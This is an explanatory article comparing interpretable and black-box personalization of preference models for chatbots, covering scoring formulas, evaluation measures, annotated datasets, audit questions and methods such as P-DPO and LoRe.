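# Interpretable and Black-Box Personalization of Preference Models: Accuracy Against Auditability

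## What a personalized preference model is and what it means to audit one

A preference model predicts which of two responses from an AI system a person will prefer. Developers fit it to people's past choices, then use its scores to train chatbots. A preference model used this way is usually called a "reward model". Most preference models pool the choices of many people and score responses the same way for everyone. A personalized preference model adds a part that differs from user to user, so it can predict that one person will pick the short answer and another the long one.

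Developers can make the personalized part of a preference model readable, for example by using a weight on the phrase "uses paragraphs instead of lists". In black-box personalization, they instead use parameters that have no meaning in words. These parameters can capture anything in a user's choices that helps prediction, which should make them more accurate, but nobody can readily tell what they captured. Researchers disagree about how much accuracy black-box parameters add and how much it matters that people can't read them.

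### From one choice to a score

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to sleep better. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) contrasts two answers: one sentence about regular hours, caffeine and a dark bedroom, and a long reply with headings, numbered steps and bullet points. The person picks one, and a dataset records the question, both answers and the choice, but not the reason for it. Someone who picks the long reply may like lists, or may have chosen it because only that reply mentioned seeing a clinician.

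Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, describe three steps in making such a dataset: someone writes a prompt, one or more language models produce candidate responses, and a person labels the better one. If the two responses in each pair from the second step never differ on some point, such as religious versus secular values, no number of labels will reveal a preference about it.

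A single choice is too little to fit anything to. OpenAI's InstructGPT, the 2022 model that set the standard recipe, used comparisons on about 33,000 prompts, by Lambert's account. The usual way to turn such choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each response a score, r, and ties the scores to the chance that a person prefers response A to response B:

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

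If A scores one point more than B, the chance that the person prefers A is 1 / (1 + 0.37), or about 73%. A lead of two points makes it 88%, and equal scores make it 50%. The predictions depend only on the difference between scores, so adding ten points to every response doesn't change them, and a score of 4 is meaningful only in comparison with another score.

Training uses this formula to fit the model to recorded choices. For each pair, the model computes the probability of the response the person chose, and the penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability. The penalty is 0.31 if the chosen response scores one point higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores one point lower. Training makes small adjustments to the model's parameters, pair after pair, to lower the average penalty.

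The model that produces the scores is usually a language model. Its billions of weights were first set by training it to predict the next word across a large part of the internet. Fine-tuning means training it further on a smaller, more specialized dataset, which adjusts those weights for a new task. To make a preference model, the developer adds a small layer that turns the network's internal representation of a prompt and response into one number, then fine-tunes on the recorded pairs, often in a single pass so that the model does not memorize them. The resulting model can respond to tone, relevance, length and many other features, but no individual weight stands for any of them. This makes a fine-tuned preference model the standard black box to compare readable models with.

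*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the formula as a local approximation to a complex feedback process, useful because it yields a simple training rule. It does not claim that human values really are single numbers. The formula also leaves out differences between people. Suppose 100 people each compare a list with a paragraph many times, and 80% of all the choices go to the list. The single score gap that best fits these choices is about 1.4 points, which gives every person an 80% chance of choosing the list. That would be right if each person chose the list 80% of the time, but badly wrong if 80 people always chose it and 20 never did. A model that pools the choices cannot distinguish these two populations, which is what personalization tries to do.

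### What the scores do to a language model

A developer can use a preference model to change how a chatbot writes. In rejection sampling, the simplest method Lambert describes, the chatbot generates several answers to a prompt, the preference model scores them, and the developer fine-tunes the chatbot on the highest-scoring ones. Reinforcement learning adjusts the chatbot's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely in general, and subtracts a penalty from the score that grows as the chatbot drifts from its starting point. Because the score only approximates what people want, a chatbot trained without the penalty can end up producing text that scores well but reads badly.

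Another family of methods trains the chatbot without a separate preference model. The best known, direct preference optimization, trains it on the pairs directly, raising the probability of chosen responses relative to rejected ones. Personalization is then part of the chatbot itself, so there is no separate scoring model to inspect. In all these methods, the chatbot moves towards whatever patterns predicted the choices, including ones nobody meant to reward.

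### Measuring prediction

A preference model that has memorized its training pairs will score very well on them, so researchers set some choices aside and test on those. Held-out accuracy is the share of these unseen choices in which the model gave the higher score to the response the person picked; random guessing gets 50%. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, set aside whole turns of conversation instead of single pairs. A person who picks one answer out of four produces three pairs with the same winner, and a model trained on two of them would have an unfair advantage in predicting the third.

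The other common measure is AUC, short for "area under the curve". Google's machine learning teaching page *Classification* defines it as the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. For preference data, a pair can be called positive if the person chose response A and negative if the person chose B. In an invented example with four pairs, the person chose A in two, where the model had given A a 90% and a 45% chance, and B in the other two, where it had given A 40% and 20%. Accuracy is three out of four, because the model gave A less than a 50% chance in one of the pairs where the person chose A. AUC is a perfect 1, because the model gave A a higher chance in both pairs where the person chose A than in either pair where the person chose B. Accuracy here depends on the 50% cutoff, while AUC depends only on the ranking, so an accuracy from one study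 is not comparable to an AUC from another.

Since guessing already earns 0.5 on either measure, raw ratios flatter weak models. A fairer comparison takes 0.5 off first. Suppose three models reach these scores on the same held-out choices:

| Model (invented figures) | AUC | Gain over guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Named features, same for everyone | 0.68 | 0.18 |
| Fine-tuned, same for everyone | 0.74 | 0.24 |
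| Fine-tuned and personalized | 0.76 | 0.26 |

The model with named features achieves 0.18 / 0.24, or 75%, of the fine-tuned population model's gain. Dividing the raw scores would have given 92%. Movva and colleagues report their results this way, and they compare against a fine-tuned model instead of a perfect score because people's choices are too noisy for any model to predict them all.

In the same figures, black-box personalization in the bottom row is 0.08 ahead of the top row, but only 0.02 of that comes from fitting the individual user. The other 0.06 comes from fine-tuning, which improves the model's assessment of responses for all users. Someone who compares only those two rows could credit the whole gain to personalization. The gap between named features and a fine-tuned model is separate from the gap between a population model and a personalized one, and evidence about one gap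 is weak evidence about the other.

### Where named features come from

People can write a list of features by hand, such as length, politeness and humour, but it includes only the features they thought of. A sparse autoencoder can derive the list from the data.

Movva and colleagues turn each response into an embedding, a vector of numbers that a separate model computes from text so that similar texts get similar vectors. They then subtract one response's vector from the other's. The difference captures much of what distinguishes the two responses, but the information is spread across all the numbers, so no single number corresponds to a trait such as formality. The autoencoder is a small network that must reconstruct this difference from 32 features, of which only about four may be active on a typical pair. Under this restriction, features capture contrasts that recur across many pairs,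 such as emojis against none, or a direct answer against a clarifying question. When the researchers tried larger sets, the features were more redundant and harder to interpret, and predictions improved little.

The features are initially unnamed. To name each one, the researchers show a language model five pairs on which the feature is strongly active and ask what distinguishes the responses. They then fit one weight per feature to the recorded choices. Each prediction is a sum of about four terms, each labeled with a phrase, so a person can go through it by hand. How far to trust the sum depends on the phrases, which are the language model's guesses from five pairs.

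### What can differ from one user to the next

The smallest possible per-user term is one weight on one named feature. If most people in a dataset favour lists, the population weight on "paragraphs instead of lists" is negative. A user who keeps choosing paragraphs gets their own positive weight on that feature. This is called selective personalization because every other weight stays at its population value.

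Other designs let a user's whole profile of weights vary. Eldagla and colleagues learn a small set of scoring directions that all users share, and represent each user's weights on those directions as a population part plus a personal deviation. Setting the deviations to zero leaves a single population model, which makes it easy to measure what the deviations contribute.

A user embedding is a learned vector that stands for one person. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses ten such vectors per user and places them in front of the prompt, where they act like ten extra words that people can't read. The method trains these vectors together with the chatbot's weights, using the user's past ratings. A new user gets a generic embedding.

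A more extensive approach changes the network itself. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026), a position paper, favours adapters, small add-on sets of weights that a system can store and swap across millions of users. The most extensive approach would give each user a complete model. A model with eight billion weights at two bytes each would need 16 gigabytes of storage per person.

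The size of a term has little to do with how readable it is. Eight personal weights on eight unnamed directions are as opaque as an embedding. Eldagla and colleagues point out that one can remix the directions and adjust the weights to match without changing any predictions, so an individual weight in their model has no fixed meaning. A written profile may run to a page, but anyone can read it, because it is a description of the user in ordinary language that the model receives along with the prompt. Commercial chatbots typically personalize in roughly this way, by putting information about the user into the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation.

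### Two datasets that say who chose what

All of this requires knowing which person made each choice, and many preference datasets do not record that. Anthropic's widely used HH dataset has 169,352 comparisons but no way to tell its annotators apart. Two public datasets identify their annotators by pseudonymous codes, and much of the evidence on personalization comes from them.

| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
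|---|---|---|
| People | 1,500, born in 75 countries | 3,603, living in five countries |
| Choices recorded | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Median choices per person | 19 | 67 |
| Source of the responses | 21 language models | one language model |
| Share not in English | 1% | 66% |
| Collected | late 2023 | spring and autumn 2025 |

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, first surveyed each participant about their background, their values and how they thought an AI should behave. Each participant then held about six conversations, some on any subject and some on a value they cared about or a controversy in their community. Up to four different models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the system recorded as a hidden score from 1 to 100. The top-rated model then continued the conversation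 alone, offering two versions of each reply. These versions were more alike than the opening answers and received closer ratings. The researchers also told all the models to keep to 50 words, which limits the effect of length on the ratings but leaves little room for the headings and long lists that people now argue about.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, built Community Alignment because they doubted that drawing answers from many models, as that method does, produces enough variety. To test this, they had the polling firm YouGov ask 15,000 people, 3,000 in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, to choose between responses selected to express different values. People's preferences varied widely within each country, but the 21 models they tested all leaned towards secular values and self-expression in English.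 In 60 to 80% of cases, four answers from one model included none that expressed traditional values, or none that put security first.

For Community Alignment the researchers therefore used one model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and asked it to write several responses at once that "represent diverse values". In the opening turn annotators saw three of these and one ordinary response; in later turns they saw four of the diverse kind. (The survey's 15,000 participants are sometimes mistaken for the dataset's annotators, Eldagla and colleagues being one case. The dataset has 3,603.)

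The change in sampling greatly affects what a model can learn. For PRISM's prompts, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o label which response was closer to, for example, traditional values, as a perfectly consistent traditional user might. They then fine-tuned a small Llama model on these labels. The tuned model expressed traditional values better than the untuned one in 56% of comparisons when trained on PRISM's original responses, close to the 50% expected by chance, and in 81% when trained on responses written for diversity. GPT-4o both supplied the labels and judged the results, so the exact percentages deserve some caution, but it was the judge in both conditions and the gap between them is wide.

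Community Alignment also covers only some kinds of preference. Movva and colleagues ran their autoencoder on both datasets and found that PRISM's response pairs differed mainly in tone, style and whether the model engaged with a sensitive subject at all. Community Alignment's pairs differed in content, such as practical steps versus advice on mindset, while their style stayed fairly constant. If a personalized model detects no individual differences in either dataset, people's preferences may be similar, or the response pairs may not vary in the ways that would reveal their differences.

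### Four questions for an audit

An audit of a personalized preference model is a check, by someone other than the model, of what it learned, whether that is permitted, and whether anyone can correct it. The auditor might be a reviewer at the developer, a regulator, or the user. It comes down to four questions:

1. What did the model learn about this user?
2. Do the rules permit it?
3. Can someone correct or remove it?
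4. Can someone check it for all users before release?

Zhang and colleagues give a concrete example. A user writes "I'm struggling with a loss", and one response offers the comfort of faith while the other gives secular advice. The user might pick the religious response here and in a few similar conversations, and also happen to like responses written in paragraphs.

If the model uses named features, an auditor can answer the first question by looking up the user's weight on "invokes religious faith", provided that the phrase describes the feature accurately. If the model uses an embedding, the auditor has only a column of numbers and must run the model with and without it on test prompts, then compare the results. The comparison will reveal a religious leaning only if the test prompts include some that bring it out.

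Answering the second question requires an answer to the first and a rule about what the system may adapt to. A developer may be willing to adapt formatting but not anything that touches religion or politics, for fear of telling people only what they already believe. Movva and colleagues argue that black-box methods hide this decision, because the system adapts to whatever predicts the user's choices and nobody decides which traits are fair to use.

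Correcting and removing are different operations. Almost any design allows the crudest form of removal, deleting the user's term and falling back on the population model or a generic embedding. This deletes the harmless preference for paragraphs along with the inference about religion. Removing only the inference requires knowing where it is in the model. Deletion may also be incomplete. In a system like the one in *PRISM-X*, where Kirk and colleagues train the embeddings and the shared weights together, erasing one person's embedding does not undo the effect of that person's ratings on the shared weights.

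The fourth question is whether a reviewer can audit the model for all users before release. A reviewer can easily read one user's written profile, but not a million of them. With selective personalization, the reviewer can go through the list of features once, remove those that should not be allowed to vary between users, and cap the weights on the rest. These limits also apply to future users, whose profiles or embeddings do not yet exist to be inspected.

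## The case for personalizing only named features

A developer with a readable list of features can decide which of them may differ between users before fitting a model to any user's data. Movva and colleagues argue for making this decision deliberately. In their workflow, the developer finds the features on which people disagree, picks those that seem safe to adapt, and collects choices that show each user's preferences on them. A chatbot could then adapt to a user's preference for paragraphs over bullet points without adapting to that user's politics.

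Personalizing only named features helps only if people disagree about something harmless and a short history of choices is enough to tell what a given user prefers. The researchers looked for both conditions in Community Alignment.

### From response pairs to weights

The method first uses only the difference between the two responses' embeddings, a list of 1,536 numbers, without considering which response people chose. The researchers leave out the prompt because a response usually makes clear what the person asked, as when it opens with "For a trip to Rome under $1000". Adding the prompt made little difference to prediction on average, although it helped noticeably on Anthropic's HH dataset.

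The sparse autoencoder multiplies these numbers by a learned table of weights to get its 32 features, then uses a second table to rebuild the original 1,536 numbers from the few features that stay active. The limit of four active features is an average over each training batch, because the network keeps only the strongest activations in the batch, four times as many as there are pairs. Two responses that differ in many ways can therefore use six or seven features, while two near-copies use one. The training penalty also includes the error in rebuilding the numbers from the first eight features alone, which pushes broad contrasts into those eight and leaves finer ones to the other 24.

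A feature's value can be positive or negative. On a feature for bulleted lists, a positive value means response A uses them more, a negative value means response B does, and zero means the two do not differ. Many sparse autoencoders do not allow negative values. In this setting, that restriction made the network use two features for one contrast, one for each order of the responses.

A language model names each feature from five pairs, sampled from the 5% on which the feature is most active. It repeats this five times with different samples, and the researchers keep the description that best predicts the feature's values on 300 other pairs. They discard any feature whose best description does not correlate significantly with those values. On Community Alignment, they kept 31 of the 32 features.

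Only now do people's choices come in. For each feature, the researchers fit a logistic regression:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(α + βz + γℓ)))

Here z is the feature's value for the pair and ℓ is the difference in word count. The regression fits the constant α and the weights β and γ to the choices. This is the Bradley–Terry formula again, with the gap between the two scores written as a sum. The researchers rescale z and ℓ so that one unit is one standard deviation. To predict choices, they include all the features in the sum at once.

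The regression includes the length term ℓ because people often favour longer responses. If lists in a dataset tend to be longer than paragraphs, then without ℓ the coefficient on lists would also reflect the preference for length.

With length held constant, 29 of the 31 features predict choices on Community Alignment. Paragraphs are the least preferred feature. A response's predicted chance of winning is 48 percentage points lower when it uses paragraphs and the other response uses a list than when the formats are swapped. Its chance is 36 points higher when it is the one with concrete, practical suggestions than when the other response is.

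These weights show which features correlate with people's choices, but those features may not be the reasons for the choices. Responses that stress environmental sustainability lose 34 points, although 75% of the dataset's annotators place themselves on the left or in the centre. The annotators were probably rejecting advice that users hadn't asked for. In one pair, someone asks for an elegant outfit for a formal event, and one response recommends renting or thrift shopping because it is better for the environment. A developer who took the weight for a political attitude would be misreading it.

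Other work also suggests that a list of about 30 features can cover many of the reasons behind people's preferences. Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025), in *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, took 18,319 choices from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two language models. They had GPT-4o suggest reasons for each choice, then merged the resulting 4,469 phrases into categories. Twenty-one categories, such as clarity, thoroughness and conciseness, cover more than 89% of the phrases. As a check, they asked 50 people to pick likely reasons for some of the choices from a set of options, and these people picked "other reason(s)" about 8% of the time.

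Vodrahalli and colleagues suggest that a system could describe each user as a combination of the 21 categories, but they did not fit such descriptions to any individuals. The categories could cover the reasons behind choices without predicting the choices themselves. Clarity, the most common category, appears in 48% of choices, but it probably does little to distinguish users because almost everyone wants clear answers.

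### Finding out where people disagree

A population weight is an average, so it can hide disagreement among annotators. To detect this disagreement, Movva and colleagues let a feature's weight in the regression vary by annotator and assume these weights follow a normal distribution with mean β and standard deviation τ. They call a feature subjective if τ is large.

Fitting each annotator separately and taking the standard deviation of the results would overstate τ, because each estimate also contains noise. If the separate estimates have a standard deviation of 0.60 and each has a standard error of 0.43, the real spread between people is √(0.60² − 0.43²), or about 0.42, because variances add. The researchers used two standard estimators that extend this idea to annotators with unequal amounts of data, and the two ranked the features almost identically. When they split the annotators into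 halves and ranked the features in each half, the rankings correlated at 0.77.

The table shows the five most subjective features on Community Alignment, with the least subjective one for comparison. The last column is the share of people whose weight would have the opposite sign to the average weight if the weights follow a normal distribution.

| Feature | β | τ | Implied share with the opposite sign |
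|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraphs instead of an itemized list | −0.37 | 0.42 | 19% |
| Prose without an outline or letter template | −0.25 | 0.22 | 13% |
| Practical suggestions without ethical or systemic critique | 0.39 | 0.22 | 4% |
| Environmental sustainability | −0.28 | 0.22 | 10% |
| Cultural or spiritual reflections instead of practical details | −0.26 | 0.21 | 11% |
| No discussion of food or cooking | 0.02 | 0.07 | 39% |

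For paragraphs, zero lies 0.37 / 0.42 = 0.88 standard deviations above the mean, and 19% of a normal distribution lies beyond that point. The paper's estimate is 18%, and rounding in the published β and τ is enough to explain the difference.

Most of that 19% have only a mild preference. When two responses are equally long and otherwise equally appealing, but one is a standard deviation further towards prose, a person with the average weight picks that one 41% of the time. Someone one τ above the average picks it 51% of the time, and someone one τ below picks it 31% of the time. The food feature shows why the researchers rank features by τ rather than by the share of people on each side. People split almost evenly on it, but their weights are all so close to zero that personalizing it would change almost nothing.

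The 19% also depends on the assumed bell curve. If half the annotators had a weight of +0.05 and the other half −0.79, the mean and spread would be the same, but nobody would have more than a slight preference for paragraphs.

People also ask about different things. Someone who mostly requests travel itineraries has more reason to like lists than someone who asks about grief, but in a separate regression for each annotator, this looks like a difference in taste. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) separated taste from context on PRISM, using twelve features calculated from the text by fixed rules. They let each weight vary between people and also between one person's conversations. People still differed consistently on several features, most of all length, so some disagreement about style does seem to come from personal taste. But the median participant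 had only six conversations, and simulations showed that this was too few to estimate individual weights well.

### Fitting one user

Movva and colleagues first fit a population model to people who had made fewer than 100 annotations. Then, for each more prolific annotator, they add a personal offset, δ, to the population weight, β, on each chosen feature. The offset stays at zero for every other feature.

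With little data, an unrestricted offset would mostly fit noise. The method therefore gives δ a prior, an assumption about its likely values before seeing the user's choices. The prior is a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation τ, which adds δ² / (2τ²) to the penalty that the fit minimizes. A large offset must improve the predictions enough to outweigh this added term, which is smaller for features where people are known to differ widely, because τ is larger there.

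Consider an invented user whose own choices, taken alone, suggest a weight of +0.5 on paragraphs, with a standard error of 0.4. The population weight is −0.37. To a good approximation, the fitted weight is an average of these two numbers, and the user's own estimate gets this share:

τ² / (τ² + standard error²) = 0.42² / (0.42² + 0.4²) = 0.176 / 0.336 = 0.52

The fitted weight is −0.37 + 0.52 × (0.5 − (−0.37)), or about +0.09. It is close to zero, even though the user's choices suggested a clear liking for paragraphs, because most people dislike them and there is little evidence about this user. Under the model, there is still about a 38% chance that the user's true weight is negative. With four times as many choices, the standard error would fall to 0.2, and if the user's own estimate stayed at +0.5, the fitted weight would rise to about +0.34.

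The same calculation keeps a user's fitted weight close to the population's on features where people agree. On the food feature, τ is 0.07. If the user's own estimate there were +0.5 with the same standard error, it would get a share of only 3%, and the fitted weight would barely move from the population's 0.02.

### What one personal weight adds

To test this, the researchers personalized a single feature, paragraphs versus lists. They fitted each prolific annotator's offset on between one and 16 of that person's conversations and measured AUC on the rest. The gain over the population model was statistically significant and grew with the number of conversations, reaching 1.1% at 16. AUC for named features on this dataset is about 0.69, so the gain is around 0.01 whether 1.1% is absolute or relative. This is small, about a twentieth of the named features' existing gain over random guessing,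 but it takes only one extra number per user.

When conversations were few, the gains were larger if the researchers chose the examples with the most extreme values of the feature instead of a random sample. In the regression, each pair adds p(1 − p)z² to the precision of the estimated weight, where p is the predicted chance that the person picks response A and z is the difference between the two responses on the feature. A pair with z = 2 therefore adds four times as much as one with z = 1, and a pair that doesn't differ on the feature adds nothing. Only 16% of the pairs in Community Alignment differ on paragraphs versus lists, so most of a random sample adds nothing to the estimate of that weight. At even odds, reaching the invented user's standard error of 0.4 takes 25 pairs with z = 1 but only about six with z = 2. A deployed chatbot could create pairs with large differences, for example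 by offering a new user the same answer as a list and as prose.

The evidence comes from one dataset, the only one of the seven studied that the researchers judged to have enough choices per person. Even there, they write, each person made too few choices to fit many features at once. They also ranked the features by how much prolific annotators disagree, then tested personalization on prolific annotators, so the test group's own data may have influenced the choice of feature. This probably matters little, since the spread for paragraphs is almost twice that of the next feature. A bigger concern is that the gain may not carry over to other designs and datasets. Eldagla and colleagues, who let a whole profile of weights vary, found no reliable gain on Community Alignment or PRISM. Chen and colleagues found that personal information improved accuracy on PRISM by at most 0.13 percentage points.

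### Why style may vary and politics may not

Movva and colleagues worry about adapting to everything that predicts a user's choices, because what people pick in the moment may differ from what they say they want, and because the system may lead them into echo chambers. On echo chambers, they cite *Personalisation within bounds* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023), which sets out the argument at length.

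Kirk and colleagues point out that chatbots already reflect particular people's preferences, usually those of a small group of paid annotators. In one project they cite, five contractors supplied half the data. Explicit personalization could represent far more people, but it creates a feedback loop in which users approve of responses that fit their existing views, the system produces more of them, and users see less and less that might change their minds. Kirk and colleagues warn that this could deepen political polarization across millions of users. Most of their evidence comes by analogy from social media, search engines and recommender systems, because companies had not yet put personalized models into public chatbots such as ChatGPT. They describe much of their work as informed speculation.

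They propose limiting personalization rather than abandoning it. Society has to decide which aspects of a chatbot's behaviour may vary, and how far. Users might be free to have a rude or sarcastic chatbot but not a racist one. They could have full control over tone and style, because adapting these is useful and creates few risks. The rule that formatting may vary comes from this reasoning.

The paper also proposes three tiers of control over personalization. At the top, the company that provides the model blocks content that is very likely to be illegal, such as terrorist material, and nobody at a lower tier can lift the block. In the middle, that company or one building an application on the model can add its own restrictions and requirements. At the bottom, users choose freely within what remains. Selective personalization fits this scheme well, because the list of features that may vary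 is a middle-tier restriction and a user's weight on paragraphs is a bottom-tier choice. Kirk and colleagues cautioned that such rules are only ambitions unless the technology can implement them, and that personalized models might be harder to interpret. With named features, a developer can enforce the list by fixing the offset at zero for any feature not on it.

Movva and colleagues, however, permit less personalization than Kirk and colleagues, whom they cite. Kirk and colleagues thought a chatbot might appropriately express different political views to different users, within the limits of liberal democratic values, and saw a benefit in systems that reflect the values of people whom the majority overlooks. Keeping value-laden features fixed gives up that benefit, and the fixed weights are not neutral. The population weight on cultural or spiritual reflections is −0.26 because most annotators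 preferred practical details, so the model marks down such reflections even for a grieving user who would welcome them.

The data support the worry that an unrestricted system would pick up users' politics. Three of the five most subjective features in the table concern content and values, not formatting. Movva and colleagues also tested whether weights differ between demographic groups, and the strongest evidence of a political difference was for cultural or spiritual reflections, followed by sustainability. A system that adapted to these features would be adapting to a proxy for politics, even if nobody had told it how the user votes. The weight on paragraphs, a formatting feature, also differs by age, gender and education. The tests show that such differences exist but not that they are large, and a single weight on paragraphs probably reveals very little about who someone is.

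This restraint comes from the developer's decision about which features may vary, not from the features being readable. *EXACT* (2026) adapts a chatbot's responses to named attributes during generation. Its attributes include "Formal" and "Concise", but also "Utilitarian", "Hedonist" and "Collectivist". Anyone can read these labels, but a system that uses them can still tailor its answers to a user's worldview.

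That decision can be hard to apply. One of the subjective features is a preference for practical suggestions that don't turn into ethical or systemic critique, which is partly a matter of style and partly of values. Permitted features can also pick up tastes that the developer meant to exclude. Suppose that spiritual reflections usually come in paragraphs and practical details in lists. If a user keeps choosing the reflections, the model will learn a positive offset on paragraphs, because that is the only weight it can adjust. It will then wrongly favour paragraphs on every subject, but the damage is limited because its weight on spiritual content won't change.

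Movva and colleagues concede that black-box personalization methods "may produce larger AUC gains", but they did not test any. Their fine-tuned model, which predicted better than named features, is a population model, so it does not show how much an embedding or an adapter could have learned from the same 16 conversations. They also did not measure how much accuracy a developer loses by keeping the value-laden features fixed, which would have required fitting those features for each user as well.

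## The case for fitting each user's preferences directly

Supporters of black-box personalization think selective personalization gives up too much, because it can learn about a user only through the features the developer allows to vary.

### What a list and an average leave out

People can't fully describe what they like. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, argue that users can state some preferences, but that their choices also reflect others they never mention. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, add that users would struggle to say how they want to weigh conciseness against detail, for example.

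Li and colleagues also object to fixing the dimensions of preference in advance, because nobody can list them all. This objection is strongest against lists that people write by hand. Movva and colleagues' autoencoder can find contrasts nobody thought of, but it keeps only 32, so the model has no weight to adjust for a taste that shows up in none of them. Sorting users by age, country or personality doesn't solve the problem either, because people within each group differ.

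Fitting each user's preferences directly also avoids the error that comes from averaging across users. Suppose a majority makes up a share q of users and picks response A with probability p₁, while the minority picks it with probability p₂. A population model fitted to everyone's choices predicts q·p₁ + (1 − q)·p₂. Its error is (1 − q)·|p₁ − p₂| for the majority and q·|p₁ − p₂| for the minority. In the earlier example of lists and paragraphs, the prediction is off by 20 percentage points for each of the 80 people who always choose the list and by 80 points for each of the 20 who never do. Li and colleagues prove that the minority always has the larger error, and that the minority's error grows as the majority grows.

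Cristina Gârbacea's position paper, *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that the "average user" served by a model trained on aggregated preferences may not exist. In one of its examples, 60% of annotators prefer direct answers and 40% prefer careful caveats, so the model learns to be direct. The mismatch grows with the number of preferences. If people split 60 to 40 on each of three unrelated questions of style, only about 22% are in the majority on all three.

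One objection is that current chatbots already satisfy most people. Gârbacea replies that satisfied users have nothing to compare them with, and that high average satisfaction can hide a badly served minority. Another objection is that preferences are too unstable to learn. Gârbacea replies that tastes in communication style are fairly stable, and that a good system would model unstable preferences separately. That may be right, but a more detailed model of each person needs more choices from that person, and the median PRISM participant supplied 19.

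The paper's main result is that personalization improved performance by 15–30% on LaMP, a benchmark of personalized text tasks. This is weak support for hidden parameters because LaMP, as Li and colleagues explain, was designed for systems that put a user's own writing into the prompt. That makes it a poor test of methods that learn from choices between responses.

### Four ways to fit a user

The four methods below keep the Bradley–Terry formula and make the score depend on the user. Here x is the prompt, y is a response, and σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)) turns a score gap t into a probability.

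The simplest method trains a separate preference model for each user, on that user's choices alone. For user u it minimizes the sum of

−log σ(r_u(x, y⁺) − r_u(x, y⁻))

over the user's pairs, where y⁺ is the response the user chose and y⁻ the one they rejected. An adapter avoids storing a whole network per person. The most common kind, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, leaves each large table of weights W as it is and adds the product of two thin tables, W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 16, meaning that B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, the thin tables hold 131,000 between them. Gârbacea cites a system that serves thousands of adapters at once from a single graphics processor, so storage and computing may not be the main obstacle. The main weakness is that each model learns nothing from other users.

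Personalized direct preference optimization, or P-DPO, shares most of what it learns. It is the method by which Kirk and colleagues trained the ten-vector embeddings in *PRISM-X*. Direct preference optimization treats the chatbot as its own preference model. The score of a response is

r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))

where π is the probability that the chatbot now gives the response, π₀ is the probability it gave before training, and β is a constant. A response scores highly if training has made it much more likely. Li and colleagues calculate the gap between the chosen and rejected scores twice, once with the user's embedding in front of the prompt (m_u) and once with a generic embedding (m₀), then minimize

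−α log σ(m_u) − (1 − α) log σ(m₀)

The first term fits the individual user, and the second keeps the generic embedding useful for new users. A constant α between 0 and 1 sets the balance between them. The user's embedding can be the generic one plus a personal offset, or a weighted mix of vectors, e_u = V·w_u, where all users share the vector bank V and only the weights w_u are personal.

Li and colleagues tested whether embeddings pick up preferences that nobody states. They took ten annotators from TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with pairs of summaries, and relabeled the choices so that seven always preferred the longer summary and three the shorter. For those three, the trained model produced empty responses, although its training data contained none. The researchers count this as a success, because an empty summary is the best possible one for someone who always prefers the shorter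 option. The result also shows that a fitted preference can extend far beyond the choices used to fit it.

They then used P-SOUPS, a synthetic dataset in which GPT-4 chose between responses according to six preference profiles. On average, P-DPO's answers beat those of a model that had the true profile in its prompt 70% of the time. This is some evidence that choices can teach a model more than a description does, but the model given the profile had no preference training, and GPT-4 both made the training choices and judged the answers, so some of the advantage may come from learning what GPT-4 likes in general. On PRISM's real users, P-DPO won 62–66% of comparisons against a model trained on the same choices without user embeddings, with both models given the users' demographics and stated preferences. But GPT-4o judged only 76 samples, and when Kirk and colleagues later asked 530 of the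 participants themselves, the gain over pooled training was marginal.

Variational preference learning infers a user's preferences from a few choices instead of training anything new for that user. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, assume that a hidden vector z lies behind each person's choices, so that

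P(A over B | z) = σ(r(A, z) − r(B, z))

Nobody observes z. A second network, the encoder, takes several of the user's labeled pairs and outputs a bell curve q over the values z could have. Training maximizes

E[log P(choice | z)] − KL(q(z | the user's pairs) ‖ p(z))

The first term is the average log-probability of the user's choices when z comes from q. The second measures how far q is from a default distribution p(z), which discourages the encoder from storing unnecessary information about the user. After training, the encoder can compute a new user's z immediately from their answers to two to eight survey questions.

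With a Llama 2 model, this raised accuracy from 47% for a population model to 76%. But the data contained only two artificial users, one who always preferred the more helpful response and one who always preferred the more honest response. The researchers had removed the pairs on which the two agreed, so a population model could do little better than chance on the rest. With four such users and the smaller GPT-2, accuracy rose only from 53% to 61%. Poddar and colleagues name the lack of realistic data as a key limitation.

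LoRe, short for low-rank reward modeling, gives each response several scores instead of one. In the version Bose and colleagues tested, a frozen network turns the prompt and response into an embedding e(x, y) of 4,096 numbers, a shared table A turns these into a few basis scores, and each user has one weight per score:

r_u(x, y) = w_u · A e(x, y)

Suppose response A leads response B by 2 points on the first of three basis scores, trails by 1 on the second and leads by 0.5 on the third. For a user who weights the scores 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, A leads by 1.25 points overall, which gives a 78% chance that the user chooses A. For a user with weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, A trails by 0.55 points and the chance falls to 37%. To add a new user, the system keeps the basis scoring functions fixed and fits only the weights, so a few of that user's choices might be enough.

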